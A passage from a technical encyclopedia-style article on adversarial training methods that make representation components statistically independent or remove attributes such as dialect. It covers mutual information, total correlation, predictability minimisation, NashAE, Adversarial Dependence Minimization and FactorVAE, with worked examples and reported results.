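# Adversarial training for independent representation components and for removing information from them

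## Statistical independence between parts of a representation

A neural network's encoder turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a vector of numbers called its representation. Different facts about the input are usually mixed together across that vector. Adversarial training for independent representations is a family of methods for separating those facts or removing one of them. A second network, the adversary, trains alongside the encoder and learns to detect a statistical dependence that the designer does not want, while the encoder learns to eliminate whatever dependence the adversary detects.

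The idea is older than most of deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, in which networks predict each part of a code from the other parts, in 1992. Generative adversarial networks made two-network games popular from 2014 on, and gradient reversal, a way of training an encoder against a classifier of some unwanted label, followed a year later. A more recent branch, concept erasure, often drops the second network and transforms finished vectors directly. ("Adversarial training" is also the name of an unrelated technique, which hardens classifiers by training them on deliberately perturbed inputs.)

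### A sentence vector that carries dialect

Suppose a company trains an encoder to sort social-media posts by topic. The encoder turns each post into a representation, which is a vector of a few hundred numbers. A component of the representation is one of those numbers or a block of them. The company wants the vectors to encode the topic but nothing about the post's author. However, people from different places write differently, and the vectors may retain some of these differences. The author's dialect is an attribute, meaning a labelled property of the input.

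To test whether the encoder's vectors contain information about dialect, one freezes the encoder, collects vectors for posts whose dialect is known, and trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the dialect from the vector. A probe differs from an adversary only in that the encoder no longer changes while the probe trains.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. They trained a small recurrent network to predict whether a tweet's emoji was positive or negative, on data balanced so that a blind guess at the author's race would be right half the time. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the tweet's wording and the author's location, so in practice the labels separated African American English from Standard American English. Dialect has no obvious use in predicting sentiment or in detecting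 whether a tweet mentions another user, but a probe recovered the label with 64.5% accuracy from the vectors of the sentiment encoder and 71.5% from those of an encoder trained to detect mentions.

Language models also mix content with language variety and source. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) ran the same travel phrases in 25 Arabic dialects and Modern Standard Arabic through several models. The vectors for the different varieties overlapped heavily, but a linear probe still predicted the variety above chance (about 4% with 26 options). Because the phrases had the same meaning in each variety, content could hardly explain this. The mixing also makes document comparisons less accurate. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that similarity scores between documents partly reflect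 the source or language of the text, and that removing this information improved the scores.

### Independence, mutual information and total correlation

Two variables X and Z are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate ones:

p(x, z) = p(x) · p(z) for all x and z.

Learning the value of one then leaves the odds of the other unchanged. For a representation with k components the condition is

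p(z₁, …, zₖ) = p(z₁) · … · p(zₖ),

which is mutual independence. An equivalent condition is that each component is independent of all the others taken together.

Mutual information turns this yes-or-no property into an amount:

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) · log₂ [ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ] = H(X) − H(X | Z).

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The middle expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and here it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum.

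Suppose half the posts are in dialect A and half in dialect B, and one component is positive for 80% of the A posts and 20% of the B posts. Knowing the component's sign reduces the uncertainty about a post's dialect from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the sign carries 0.28 bits of information about dialect. A probe that reads only the sign can predict the dialect with 80% accuracy. Rescaling the component, or applying any other invertible function to it, doesn't change how much information the component carries about dialect.

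Total correlation extends the measure to many components at once:

TC(z) = KL( p(z₁, …, zₖ) ‖ p(z₁) · … · p(zₖ) ).

For discrete components, the total correlation equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole vector. It is zero exactly when the components are mutually independent. With two components, it is their mutual information.

### Uncorrelated and pairwise independent components

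Many methods replace independence with a weaker condition. The most common is zero correlation, which is easy to compute but considerably weaker than independence. For example, let x₁ be uniform on [−1, 1] and let x₂ = x₁². The covariance is E[x₁³] − E[x₁] · E[x₁²], which is zero because E[x₁³] and E[x₁] are both zero by symmetry. The correlation is therefore zero, even though x₁ completely determines x₂. To see that the product rule fails, consider the events −½ < x₁ < ½ and x₂ < ¼. These are the same event and it has probability ½, so the probability that both occur is also ½, whereas independence would require ½ · ½ = ¼.

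Squaring x₁ before computing the correlation makes it exactly 1. Dependence can thus be understood as correlation that appears after some transformation of the variables. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact and shows what goes wrong when a method ignores it. Its example has two independent hidden factors, v₁ and v₂, and three observed variables: 5v₁, a cosine of v₁ with amplitude 3, and v₂. The three variables are uncorrelated, with variances 25, 4.5 and 1. Principal component analysis, the classical method for finding uncorrelated directions of high variance, keeps the first two when limited to two components, and it loses v₂ because both are functions of v₁.

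Testing components in pairs is also not enough, even with a perfect test of independence, because components can be pairwise independent but jointly dependent. For example, suppose two bits record separate fair coin tosses, and a third bit is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. But any two bits determine the third, so the joint entropy is only 2 bits, while the individual entropies sum to 3 bits. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit. An adversary restricted to pairs of components could not detect this dependence.

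### Two goals

The dependence to eliminate can lie in two different places, and the literature uses similar words for both.

One goal is to make the components independent of one another. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) assume that a fixed number of independently varying factors generated the data, such as position and scale in a picture, and aim to represent each factor in its own component. Training tries to reduce the total correlation between components and requires no labels. In the sentence example, some components would ideally represent topic and others dialect. In *Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, Brakel and Bengio (2017) seek the same kind of independence to recover separate signals, such as two speakers' voices, from recordings that mix them.

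The other goal is to make the whole representation z independent of a labelled attribute a, so that I(z; a) = 0. This needs labels for a, at least during training. In the usual terms, which come from Elazar and Goldberg, the attribute has leaked if a classifier trained on the vectors predicts it better than chance, and is guarded if nobody can train such a classifier.

Success at making components independent is weak evidence of success at removing information, and vice versa. If topic and dialect are unrelated in the data, a vector with dialect in its first component and topic in its second can have perfectly independent components, but dialect is still easy to recover from it. A vector that repeats the topic in every component may contain no information about dialect, even though its components are strongly dependent.

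### The constant code and the general objective

An encoder that maps every post to the same vector meets both goals but is useless. A constant is independent of everything, so the total correlation and the mutual information with dialect are both zero. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is also zero if the encoder draws each input's code at random from one fixed distribution with independent components, and that this code carries no information about the data either.

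Something therefore has to penalise the loss of information. For the first goal this is usually a decoder, a network that reconstructs the input from the code, with the reconstruction error added to the objective. For the second it can be the error on the task the vectors are for, such as topic classification. Either way the encoder's parameters θ minimise an expression of the form

task loss(θ) + λ · dependence(θ).

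De Plaen and colleagues derive this objective from a stricter problem: finding the lowest task loss among all encoders whose components are independent. Solving that problem directly is infeasible, so they replace the constraint with a penalty weighted by λ. When λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the objective increasingly favors the constant code.

| Work | Term that preserves information | Term that penalises dependence | Weighting |
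|---|---|---|---|
| Brakel and Bengio | Reconstruction error | How well a network tells real codes from codes with independent components | λ, on the reconstruction error |
| Kim and Mnih | Loss of a variational autoencoder (reconstruction plus a penalty on the code) | Total correlation | γ, on the total correlation |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Task classifier's error | Adversary's error, with the sign flipped | λ, on the adversary's gradient |

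Rescaling a component does not change its dependence on the others, so the dependence term does not stop components from drifting towards zero or growing without limit. Brakel and Bengio warn that their second network can then fail to track these changes, so they normalise the components before passing them to that network. De Plaen and colleagues also standardise the components, and add a penalty when a component's variance falls below 1.

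A harder problem arises when the task labels themselves depend on the attribute. If z is independent of dialect, so is every prediction computed from z alone, and those predictions cannot all be correct when the correct labels are related to dialect. This is true for any choice of λ. Elazar and Goldberg built some datasets with this property, including one in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. By the arithmetic above, the predictions of a perfect sentiment classifier on this dataset would alone contain 0.28 bits of information about gender.

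Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to reduce dialect bias in a toxicity classifier. Annotators tend to mark harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, and classifiers trained on their labels reproduce the bias. The system has an encoder, a toxicity classifier and an adversary that predicts dialect. The encoder minimises α times the toxicity error plus (1 − α) times a term that pushes the adversary's output towards 0.5, which favours neither dialect label. They chose α = 0.05, which puts most of the nominal weight on removing dialect. On a dataset of 100,000 tweets, the share of non-abusive African American English tweets wrongly flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. When they trained for more than about eight passes through the data, toxicity accuracy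 dropped drastically, and they concluded that they could not remove dialect information completely without hurting toxicity classification.

### Measuring dependence from samples

The dependence term in the general objective is hard to compute because the formulas need the probability density of the representation, and a training run has only samples. The obvious way to estimate the density, dividing the space into cells and counting the samples in each, already means filling ten billion cells for ten components with ten intervals each. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives the general argument that the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It also notes that traditional estimators often break down beyond about ten dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds in a sentence vector.

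In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that if a method takes N samples and returns a value that, whatever the distribution, lies below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, that value will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 200 bits would take about 10²⁹ samples. This limit matters for making components independent, because they can share a great deal of information, but not for removing a two-valued attribute such as dialect A or B, because I(z; a) can never exceed 1 bit.

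A trained adversary avoids densities altogether. The labelled case is the simpler one. Let the adversary predict dialect from z and let its average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits on fresh data, be L. This loss cannot on average fall below H(a | z), the uncertainty that truly remains, so

I(z; a) ≥ H(a) − L.

With two equally common dialects, H(a) is 1 bit, so an adversary loss of 0.8 bits means that the vectors carry at least 0.2 bits of information about dialect. A better adversary gives a tighter bound, and the best possible adversary gives the exact value.

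For two components, or any two variables without labels, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, use a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan. Take any function T that assigns a score to a pair (x, z). Then, in nats,

I(X; Z) ≥ (mean of T over real pairs) − ln (mean of exp T over mismatched pairs),

where shuffling the data produces the mismatched pairs. The best possible T makes the two sides equal. So one lets a neural network compute T and trains it to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The weak spot is the second mean, which can hinge on events so rare that the sample contains none of them. Belghazi and colleagues had also stated a theorem under which a fairly modest sample suffices, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

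These estimates are suitable for training because they are differentiable. The gradient that improves the adversary also passes back through z into the encoder, which can then change the vectors to lower the estimate. Brakel and Bengio observe that some of the better classical estimators, which compare distances between neighbouring points, are not differentiable. Adding the estimate to the general objective gives a minimax game in which the adversary's parameters maximise the estimated dependence and the encoder's parameters minimise the task loss plus λ times that estimate.

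Because the estimate is a lower bound, a value near zero can mean either that the dependence is gone or that this adversary failed to find it. How often the adversary fails depends on how the dependence is spread across dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared exactly 4 bits of information. When 10 hidden dimensions carried those bits, neural estimators recovered the right value from a few hundred samples. When the bits were spread over all 500 dimensions, about 0.008 bits in each, the estimate stayed far too low even with around 100,000 samples.

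## Predicting each component from the others

If the components of a representation are mutually independent, knowing all but one of them does not help predict the remaining one. An adversary can therefore test for dependence by trying to predict each component from the others, while the encoder learns to make these predictions as inaccurate as possible.

### Predictability minimisation

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, applied this idea to binary codes. He wanted each component, or code unit, to be 0 or 1 and independent of the others, and he wanted the input to be recoverable from the code. Such a code is called factorial because the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of the values of its code units.

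The encoder produces n outputs y₁, …, yₙ, each between 0 and 1. Unit i has its own predictor Pᵢ, a small network that receives the other n − 1 outputs, written y₋ᵢ, and outputs a guess at yᵢ. In the simplest version, which Schmidhuber preferred, the predictors minimise the total squared error and the encoder maximises the same quantity:

max (encoder) min (predictors) Σᵢ E[ (yᵢ − Pᵢ(y₋ᵢ))² ].

Training alternates between two passes. In the first, the encoder stays fixed while the predictors train on its current codes. In the second, the predictors stay fixed while the encoder's weights change in the direction that increases the predictors' error. The predictors no longer fit the new codes, so training returns to the first pass. A faster version updates the encoder and the predictors after every input, with a learning rate ten times higher for the predictors.

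This objective has no separate term that preserves information, yet it does not favour the constant code. The best guess under squared error is the conditional mean E[yᵢ | y₋ᵢ], the average value of yᵢ given the other units, and the error that remains is

Var(yᵢ) − Var(E[yᵢ | y₋ᵢ]).

The first term measures how much the unit varies, and the second measures how much of that variation the other units explain. A constant unit scores zero because it does not vary, and two identical units score zero because each predicts the other perfectly. Two independent fair bits score ¼ each, the highest possible variance for a number between 0 and 1. Only values at the two ends of the range reach that maximum, so the objective also pushes the units towards 0 and 1.

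Schmidhuber conjectured that whenever the data allow a binary factorial code, possibly with some constant units, such a code maximises this objective. He did not prove the general case, and he notes in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2020) that the available proof covers only binary factorial codes.

His experiments used very small problems, with ten runs of each. In some, the inputs were binary numbers. In others, each pattern had its own input line, and only that line was switched on.

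| Input patterns | Code units | Encoder updates | Runs that found a factorial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, one line each | 2 | Alternating passes | 8 of 10 |
| 4, as binary numbers | 2 | After every input | 10 of 10 |
| 16, one line each | 4 | Alternating passes | 1 of 10 |
| 16, as binary numbers | 4 | After every input | 9 of 10 |
| 4, one line each | 4 | Alternating passes | 5 of 10 |
| 4, as binary numbers | 4 | After every input | 10 of 10 |
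| 4 with unequal probabilities, as binary numbers | 2 | Alternating passes | 7 of 10 |

The input format and the update schedule changed together, so the table cannot show which caused the difference between one success and nine. Four of the nine failures in the third row came close, with 15 distinct codes for the 16 patterns.

When there were more units than the data needed, the successful runs left the spare ones constant. Four equally likely patterns contain only 2 bits of information. A third unit that recorded whether the first two differed would make each unit perfectly predictable from the other two and reduce the score to zero, whereas a constant third unit leaves the score unchanged.

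In the last row, the patterns had probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, which two independent bits can reproduce if each is 1 a third of the time. That code scores 2 on Schmidhuber's scale, but a code with dependent units that also keeps all four patterns apart scores 1.9. Because the scores are so close, gradient ascent can easily stop at a code that is not factorial. Schmidhuber recommended restarting from new random weights, and suspected that finding factorial codes may be computationally intractable in general.

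The method also worked on real images. In *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors* (Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin, 1996), it produced units that respond to edges of a particular orientation and to dark spots with bright surroundings, much like features used in image preprocessing.

Researchers dispute how closely this method resembles a generative adversarial network. The 2014 paper that introduced those networks described predictability minimisation as only a regulariser, an extra term added while a network learns some other task. Schmidhuber replied in 2020 that the competition had been the only training criterion. All the experiments in the 1992 paper used the competition alone, which supports his claim, but the paper also describes variants with a reconstruction term.

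### Constant means and changing variances

For a binary unit, the conditional mean given the others is the probability that the unit equals 1, which determines its whole conditional distribution. So if no predictor can beat a constant guess, the unit is independent of the others. The predictors must be nonlinear, however, because a linear one cannot detect the dependence of a third bit that equals 1 only when two coin tosses differ. Schmidhuber found that predictors with hidden layers led to better results.

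Real-valued components lack this guarantee, as he already noted in 1992. If every prediction fails, then

E[zᵢ | z₋ᵢ] = E[zᵢ] for every i,

a condition known as mean independence. It is stronger than zero correlation, because it rules out cases like x₂ = x₁², where a nonlinear network predicts x₂ from x₁ exactly. But it is weaker than independence, because the spread of a component can change while its mean stays the same.

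Suppose a two-component code takes four values with equal probability: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When z₁ is 1 or −1, z₂ is always 0. When z₁ is 0, z₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean of z₂ is 0 either way, but its variance is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The same holds with the components swapped. Each predictor can do no better than guess 0, so the game treats the components as independent. Yet each component has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, so the components share 1 bit of information.

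De Plaen and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a component z₁ spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a normally distributed z₂ with mean 0 and standard deviation z₁. Knowing z₁ doesn't help predict the mean of z₂, which is always 0. But a value of z₂ far from zero makes a large z₁ more likely, so the predictor for z₁ would still detect the dependence.

### NashAE

Yeats, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NashAE*, combined the prediction game with an autoencoder, which is an encoder trained together with a decoder. One regression network per component predicts it from the rest. The decoder already preserves information, so the game no longer has to. They found training more stable when the encoder minimised the covariance between each component and its prediction, instead of maximising the squared error:

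(1 − λ) · reconstruction error + λ · Σᵢ Cov(zᵢ, Pᵢ(z₋ᵢ)).

If Pᵢ is the best possible predictor, this covariance equals Var(E[zᵢ | z₋ᵢ]), the explained variance from the formula above. The encoder is therefore penalized for the variance that the other components explain, and making a component vary more does not reduce the penalty. The penalty is zero when each component is mean independent of the others. Yeats and colleagues describe the aim as statistical independence, but a shifted and rescaled copy of the four-point code would incur no penalty even though its components are dependent.

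On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, an ordinary autoencoder used all 32 of its components, and the regression networks explained on average 52% of a component's variance. At λ = 0.2, the encoder used 22 components and the explained share fell to 4%. This share does not depend on a component's scale, so shrinking the components' values cannot explain the fall. But the share measures only what the regression networks trained in the game could predict.

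Yeats and colleagues also tested whether the method finds the right number of factors. Their dataset has 360 simulated signals from a particle accelerator, which differ in only two factors, frequency and the share of each cycle that the signal is on. With 4 or 8 components available, NashAE at λ = 0.2 used exactly two in all eight runs. With 32 available, its count was off by 1 on average, and by 0.5 at λ = 0.3. The best setting of β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on the code, was off by about 3. Kim and Mnih's total-correlation method was also off by 0.5 with 32 components, but it was less accurate than NashAE with 4 or 8.

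In other comparisons, NashAE's advantage was smaller or depended on the measure. On simple images of moving shapes, it scored 96.6% on an established disentanglement test, against 96.2% for β-VAE, a difference that Yeats and colleagues did not consider significant. On CelebA, they used their own measure, which takes the best component's detection score for each labelled attribute, such as blond hair, and subtracts the second-best component's score. A concept split over several components therefore scores poorly. NashAE scored 0.543, against 0.446 for the best competitor, a variational autoencoder that also penalises total correlation.

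### Adversarial Dependence Minimization

The method of De Plaen and colleagues, Adversarial Dependence Minimization (ADM), closes the gap between mean independence and independence by changing the target of the prediction. A further small network ψᵢ transforms each component before a predictor φᵢ estimates it from the others. They call ψᵢ a probe network, but it trains during the game and transforms a component instead of reading out a label, so "transformation network" is clearer here. With d components, the objective is

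max (encoder) min (φ, ψ) (1/d) Σᵢ E[ (ψᵢ(zᵢ) − φᵢ(z₋ᵢ))² ].

The transformation networks and the predictors are trained together to make each transformed component as easy to predict as possible. Without a constraint, the transformation networks could output a constant, which is trivial to predict. ADM prevents this by standardising every transformed component to mean 0 and variance 1.

In the four-point example, ψ₂ can compute 2z₂² − 1, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability and so already has mean 0 and variance 1. It also equals 1 − 2z₁², so a predictor given z₁ can predict it exactly. The error drops from 1 to 0, and the encoder now receives a gradient that can remove the dependence.

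The theory rests on maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any transformations of two variables can produce:

mCor(u, v) = sup Cor(ψ(u), φ(v)),

where "sup" denotes the least upper bound over all non-constant functions ψ and φ with finite variance. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces the measure to Hirschfeld's work in 1935 and later work by Gebelein and Rényi, and uses it to limit the dependence between learned features and sensitive attributes.

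Maximal correlation is zero exactly when u and v are independent. To see why zero implies independence, let ψ be 1 when u falls in some set A and 0 otherwise, and define φ the same way for v and a set B. Their covariance is P(u in A and v in B) − P(u in A) · P(v in B). If the maximal correlation is zero, this difference is zero for all A and B, which is the definition of independence.

De Plaen and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum if and only if the components are mutually independent. The proof solves the game from the inside out:

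1. For a fixed encoder and fixed transformations, the best predictor is the conditional mean E[ψᵢ(zᵢ) | z₋ᵢ]. Since ψᵢ(zᵢ) has variance 1, the remaining error is 1 − Var(E[ψᵢ(zᵢ) | z₋ᵢ]).
2. The best transformation makes the explained variance as large as possible. Its upper limit is the squared maximal correlation between zᵢ and all the other components together.
3. The encoder therefore maximises the average of 1 − mCor²(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ). This average reaches its highest value, 1, only when every maximal correlation is zero. The components are then mutually independent.

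The theorem describes the global optimum and does not show that gradient training finds it. If training does find it, every predictor outputs 0 and the average error is 1, which can be checked at convergence. Passing this check is necessary for success but is only weak evidence of it, because a predictor that has learned nothing and always outputs 0 also has an error of 1.

De Plaen and colleagues trained image encoders on TinyImageNet against either linear or two-layer predictors. The prediction error converged to 1 in both cases, but the remaining dependence differed. Squared distance correlation, which is zero only under independence, was 0.0029 with linear predictors and 0.00057 with two-layer ones, about a fifth as large. Wider predictors removed more dependence, but adding a third layer made the result worse, possibly because deeper predictors are harder to train.

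The method also solves the example in which principal component analysis kept two functions of the same hidden factor. With a linear encoder and decoder, ADM instead kept 5v₁ and v₂, one variable for each factor. The retained variance fell from 29.5 to 26, and the distance correlation between the two components fell from about 0.25 to 0.008.

### Independent features in image encoders

Clevr-4 is a set of 100,000 synthetic images of objects that vary in shape, texture, colour and number. Each property has ten classes and is sampled independently of the others. De Plaen and colleagues trained two classifiers on shape, one with the ADM penalty and one without. They then classified each image by its nearest neighbours to test what else the vectors contained.

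| Training | Shape | Texture | Colour | Count | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape labels only | 100.0% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 36.1% | 0.409 |
| Shape labels and ADM | 100.0% | 83.7% | 100.0% | 39.6% | 0.067 |

Neither encoder received texture, colour or count labels. A classifier trained on shape can store the same shape information in many components, and the penalty discourages this repetition. The encoder then has to fill its components with other variation in the images, and colour and texture are apparently easy to use. Count hardly improved, so the penalty does not make the encoder learn every independent factor. The experiment also used a relaxed penalty that stops once the prediction error exceeds a set margin, because perfectly independent components may not be the best ones for classification.

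ADM's benefit over plain decorrelation is less clear in self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without labels to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. Two common methods, Barlow Twins and VICReg, penalise correlations between components to keep the encoder from giving every image the same vector. On Clevr-4, ADM and VICReg performed about equally well, with 93.8% and 93.1% on shape and 88.5% and 89.2% on texture. ADM left more dependence by the separate measure, 0.081 against 0.035.

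Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) replaced the correlation penalty of Barlow Twins with predictability minimisation in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*. To avoid training one predictor per component, they trained a single predictor to fill in a randomly hidden half of the components from the other half. They tested three predictors on standard image-classification datasets.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
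|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 34.1% | 50.8% |
| Pairwise correlation (Barlow Twins) | 92.2% | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| Linear predictor, solved exactly | 92.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| One-layer predictor, gradient descent | 90.4% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Three-layer predictor, gradient descent | 86.7% | 47.7% | 64.3% |

Zollikofer and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that removing more complex dependence improves the vectors. Their results do not show that it does harm either, because the encoders trained against deeper predictors also ended up with more redundancy. Lower redundancy did not guarantee better vectors, since the one-layer predictor trained by gradient descent left the least redundancy but gave lower accuracy than the exact linear solution.

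On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear classifier reached 63.2% accuracy on the vectors from De Plaen and colleagues' method, against 73.2% for both Barlow Twins and VICReg. This run used no transformation networks, so even an ideal optimum would have made the components only mean independent. De Plaen and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty may force the encoder to compromise on giving altered versions of an image similar vectors. Real photographs also contain related concepts, such as roads and cars, which an encoder cannot represent in independent components without distorting at least one of them.

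Independent components can also be harder for a simple classifier to use. Suppose two components are independent fair bits, and an image's class depends on whether they differ. Together the bits determine the class, but the best linear classifier gets only three of the four combinations right. A third component that recorded whether the bits differ would make the task easy, but an independence penalty would remove it because the other two predict it. It is uncertain how much this contributes to the ImageNet gap, because the penalty applied to the output of three final layers that were discarded before testing, so the classifier never used the penalised components.

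## Training a discriminator on joint and shuffled codes

The adversary can be a discriminator that tests directly whether components meet the definition of independence, instead of predicting them from one another. It compares the encoder's codes with artificial codes whose components are independent, and any difference between the two distributions is due to dependence.

### Shuffling a batch

The encoder's codes are samples of the joint distribution p(z) = p(z₁, …, zₖ). Training the discriminator also requires samples of the product of the marginals, q(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(zₖ). These come from arranging a batch of codes in a table, with one row per input and one column per component, and shuffling each column separately. Each column keeps the same values, so each component keeps its distribution, but the values in a row now come from different inputs, which breaks the dependence between them.

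The plain predictors could not detect the dependence in the earlier code with the four values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Shuffling that code's columns produces rows such as (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the encoder never outputs, and a discriminator can easily learn to recognise them.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Encode a batch and make a shuffled copy of the codes.
2. Update the discriminator so that its output moves towards 1 for real codes and towards 0 for shuffled ones.
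3. Update the encoder so that the two kinds of code become harder to tell apart, while a decoder's reconstruction error keeps the codes informative.

Kim and Mnih permute each column. Brakel and Bengio fill each entry with the value from a randomly chosen row, so a value can appear more than once. Wei and Sun (2025) report in *Half-AVAE* that the two procedures give comparable results. Both procedures only approximate q, because a row can by chance receive all its values from the same input. With two permuted columns, this happens to one row per batch on average, which hardly matters in a batch of 64 but does in a batch of 4.

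One could avoid shuffling by comparing the codes with samples from a fixed distribution that has independent components, such as a standard Gaussian, but this also forces each component to follow a particular distribution. Brakel and Bengio could not separate signals with uniform or Gaussian targets. Kim and Mnih got somewhat lower disentanglement scores with a Gaussian target than with shuffling.

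### What the best discriminator computes

Let D(z) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that z is a real code. With equal numbers of real and shuffled codes, training maximises

E_p[ ln D(z) ] + E_q[ ln(1 − D(z)) ],

where E_p is the average over real codes and E_q the average over shuffled ones. At a single point z, the contribution is p(z) ln D + q(z) ln(1 − D). Its derivative with respect to D is p(z)/D − q(z)/(1 − D), which is zero when

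D*(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

This is the maximum because the contribution is concave in D. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) gives this result, with p as the distribution of real data and q as the distribution of a generator's output.

Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the denominators and leaves p(z)/q(z), the density ratio. Averaging its logarithm over real codes gives

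E_p[ ln( D*(z) / (1 − D*(z)) ) ] = E_p[ ln( p(z) / q(z) ) ] = TC(z).

An ordinary classifier therefore estimates the total correlation without computing a density. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE uses this estimate as its penalty. The encoder update treats the discriminator as fixed, which ignores how the density ratio changes with the encoder. With an ideal discriminator, the ignored terms average to zero, so the gradient is still exact.

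In the original GAN game, the encoder instead minimises the same expression that the discriminator maximises. Substituting D* turns it into

2 · JSD(p, q) − ln 4,

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2. Both this divergence and total correlation are zero only when p = q, so the two games have the same ideal solution. Away from that solution they behave differently, since total correlation has no upper limit and the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. For the four-point code, D* is 2/3 at the four real values and 0 everywhere else. The total correlation is ln 2 (the 1 bit found earlier), while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.22 nats. Brakel and Bengio mostly used the Jensen–Shannon version, having found in preliminary experiments that a version for mutual information was harder to optimise.

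### Two correlated Gaussian components

Suppose a code has two components, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and their correlation is ρ = 0.8. The total correlation is

−½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln(0.36) ≈ 0.51 nats,

or 0.74 bits. Shuffling leaves two independent standard Gaussians, and the density ratio is

p(z)/q(z) = (1/0.6) · exp( −(0.64 z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + 0.64 z₂²) / 0.72 ).

At the point (1, 1), the exponent is 0.32/0.72 ≈ 0.44, so the ratio is 1.67 · 1.56 ≈ 2.60. The best discriminator outputs 2.60/3.60 ≈ 0.72 there, which is the fraction of codes near this point that are real.

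| Code | Density ratio p/q | Discriminator output | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.67 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| (1, 1) | 2.60 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| (2, 2) | 9.86 | 0.91 | 2.29 |
| (1, −1) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −3.49 |

The log ratio is strongly negative at (1, −1), but real codes rarely fall there, and its average over all real codes is 0.51. To lower this average, the encoder must move codes away from regions such as (2, 2), where real codes are overrepresented. Reducing the correlation to 0.4 would lower the total correlation to 0.09 nats. At zero correlation, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

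### Separating mixed signals

Brakel and Bengio tested the construction on source separation in 2017. They mixed six synthetic signals, including a square wave, sine waves and random noise, and separately mixed a man's speech, a woman's speech and noise. The encoder received only the mixtures. Because independence cannot determine the order or scale of the sources, they matched each true signal to a component using the best overall pairing and scored the result by the average absolute correlation.

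| Sources | Mixture | Adversarial method | FastICA | Specialised nonlinear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Linear | 0.999 | 1.000 | – |
| Synthetic | Linear, then distorted | 0.979 | 0.833 | 0.992 |
| Synthetic | Two nonlinear layers | 0.967 | 0.917 | – |
| Speech and noise | Linear | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Speech and noise | Linear, then distorted | 0.993 | 0.899 | 0.957 |

Adversarial training had no advantage over FastICA, a classical algorithm for linear mixtures, when the mixture was linear. It helped when a nonlinear function distorted each mixed signal, although a method designed for this case did better on the synthetic sources. The mixture with two nonlinear layers turned six sources into 24 observed signals. Independence is not guaranteed to identify the sources in that case, but FastICA's score of 0.917 suggests that the mixture was still fairly close to linear.

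For the distorted mixtures, the best results came from a flexible encoder and a decoder that could compute only a linear mixture followed by a separate distortion of each signal. So the method relied on building the right kind of mixing into the decoder as well as on independence.

Choosing between training runs was difficult. The model with the lowest loss on held-out data usually did not separate the signals well, partly because the adversarial loss is also low when the discriminator has diverged. Brakel and Bengio instead ran each setting five times and preferred the settings whose losses varied least. This method worked for shuffling, but not for a variant in which a second network generated the independent codes. On the distorted synthetic signals, that variant scored 0.710 with the setting they selected and 0.980 with the best one in hindsight.

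### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih brought the construction to image representations in 2018. They started from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each component and then draws the code from the corresponding Gaussian. FactorVAE minimises

reconstruction error + KL( e(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ) + γ · TC(z),

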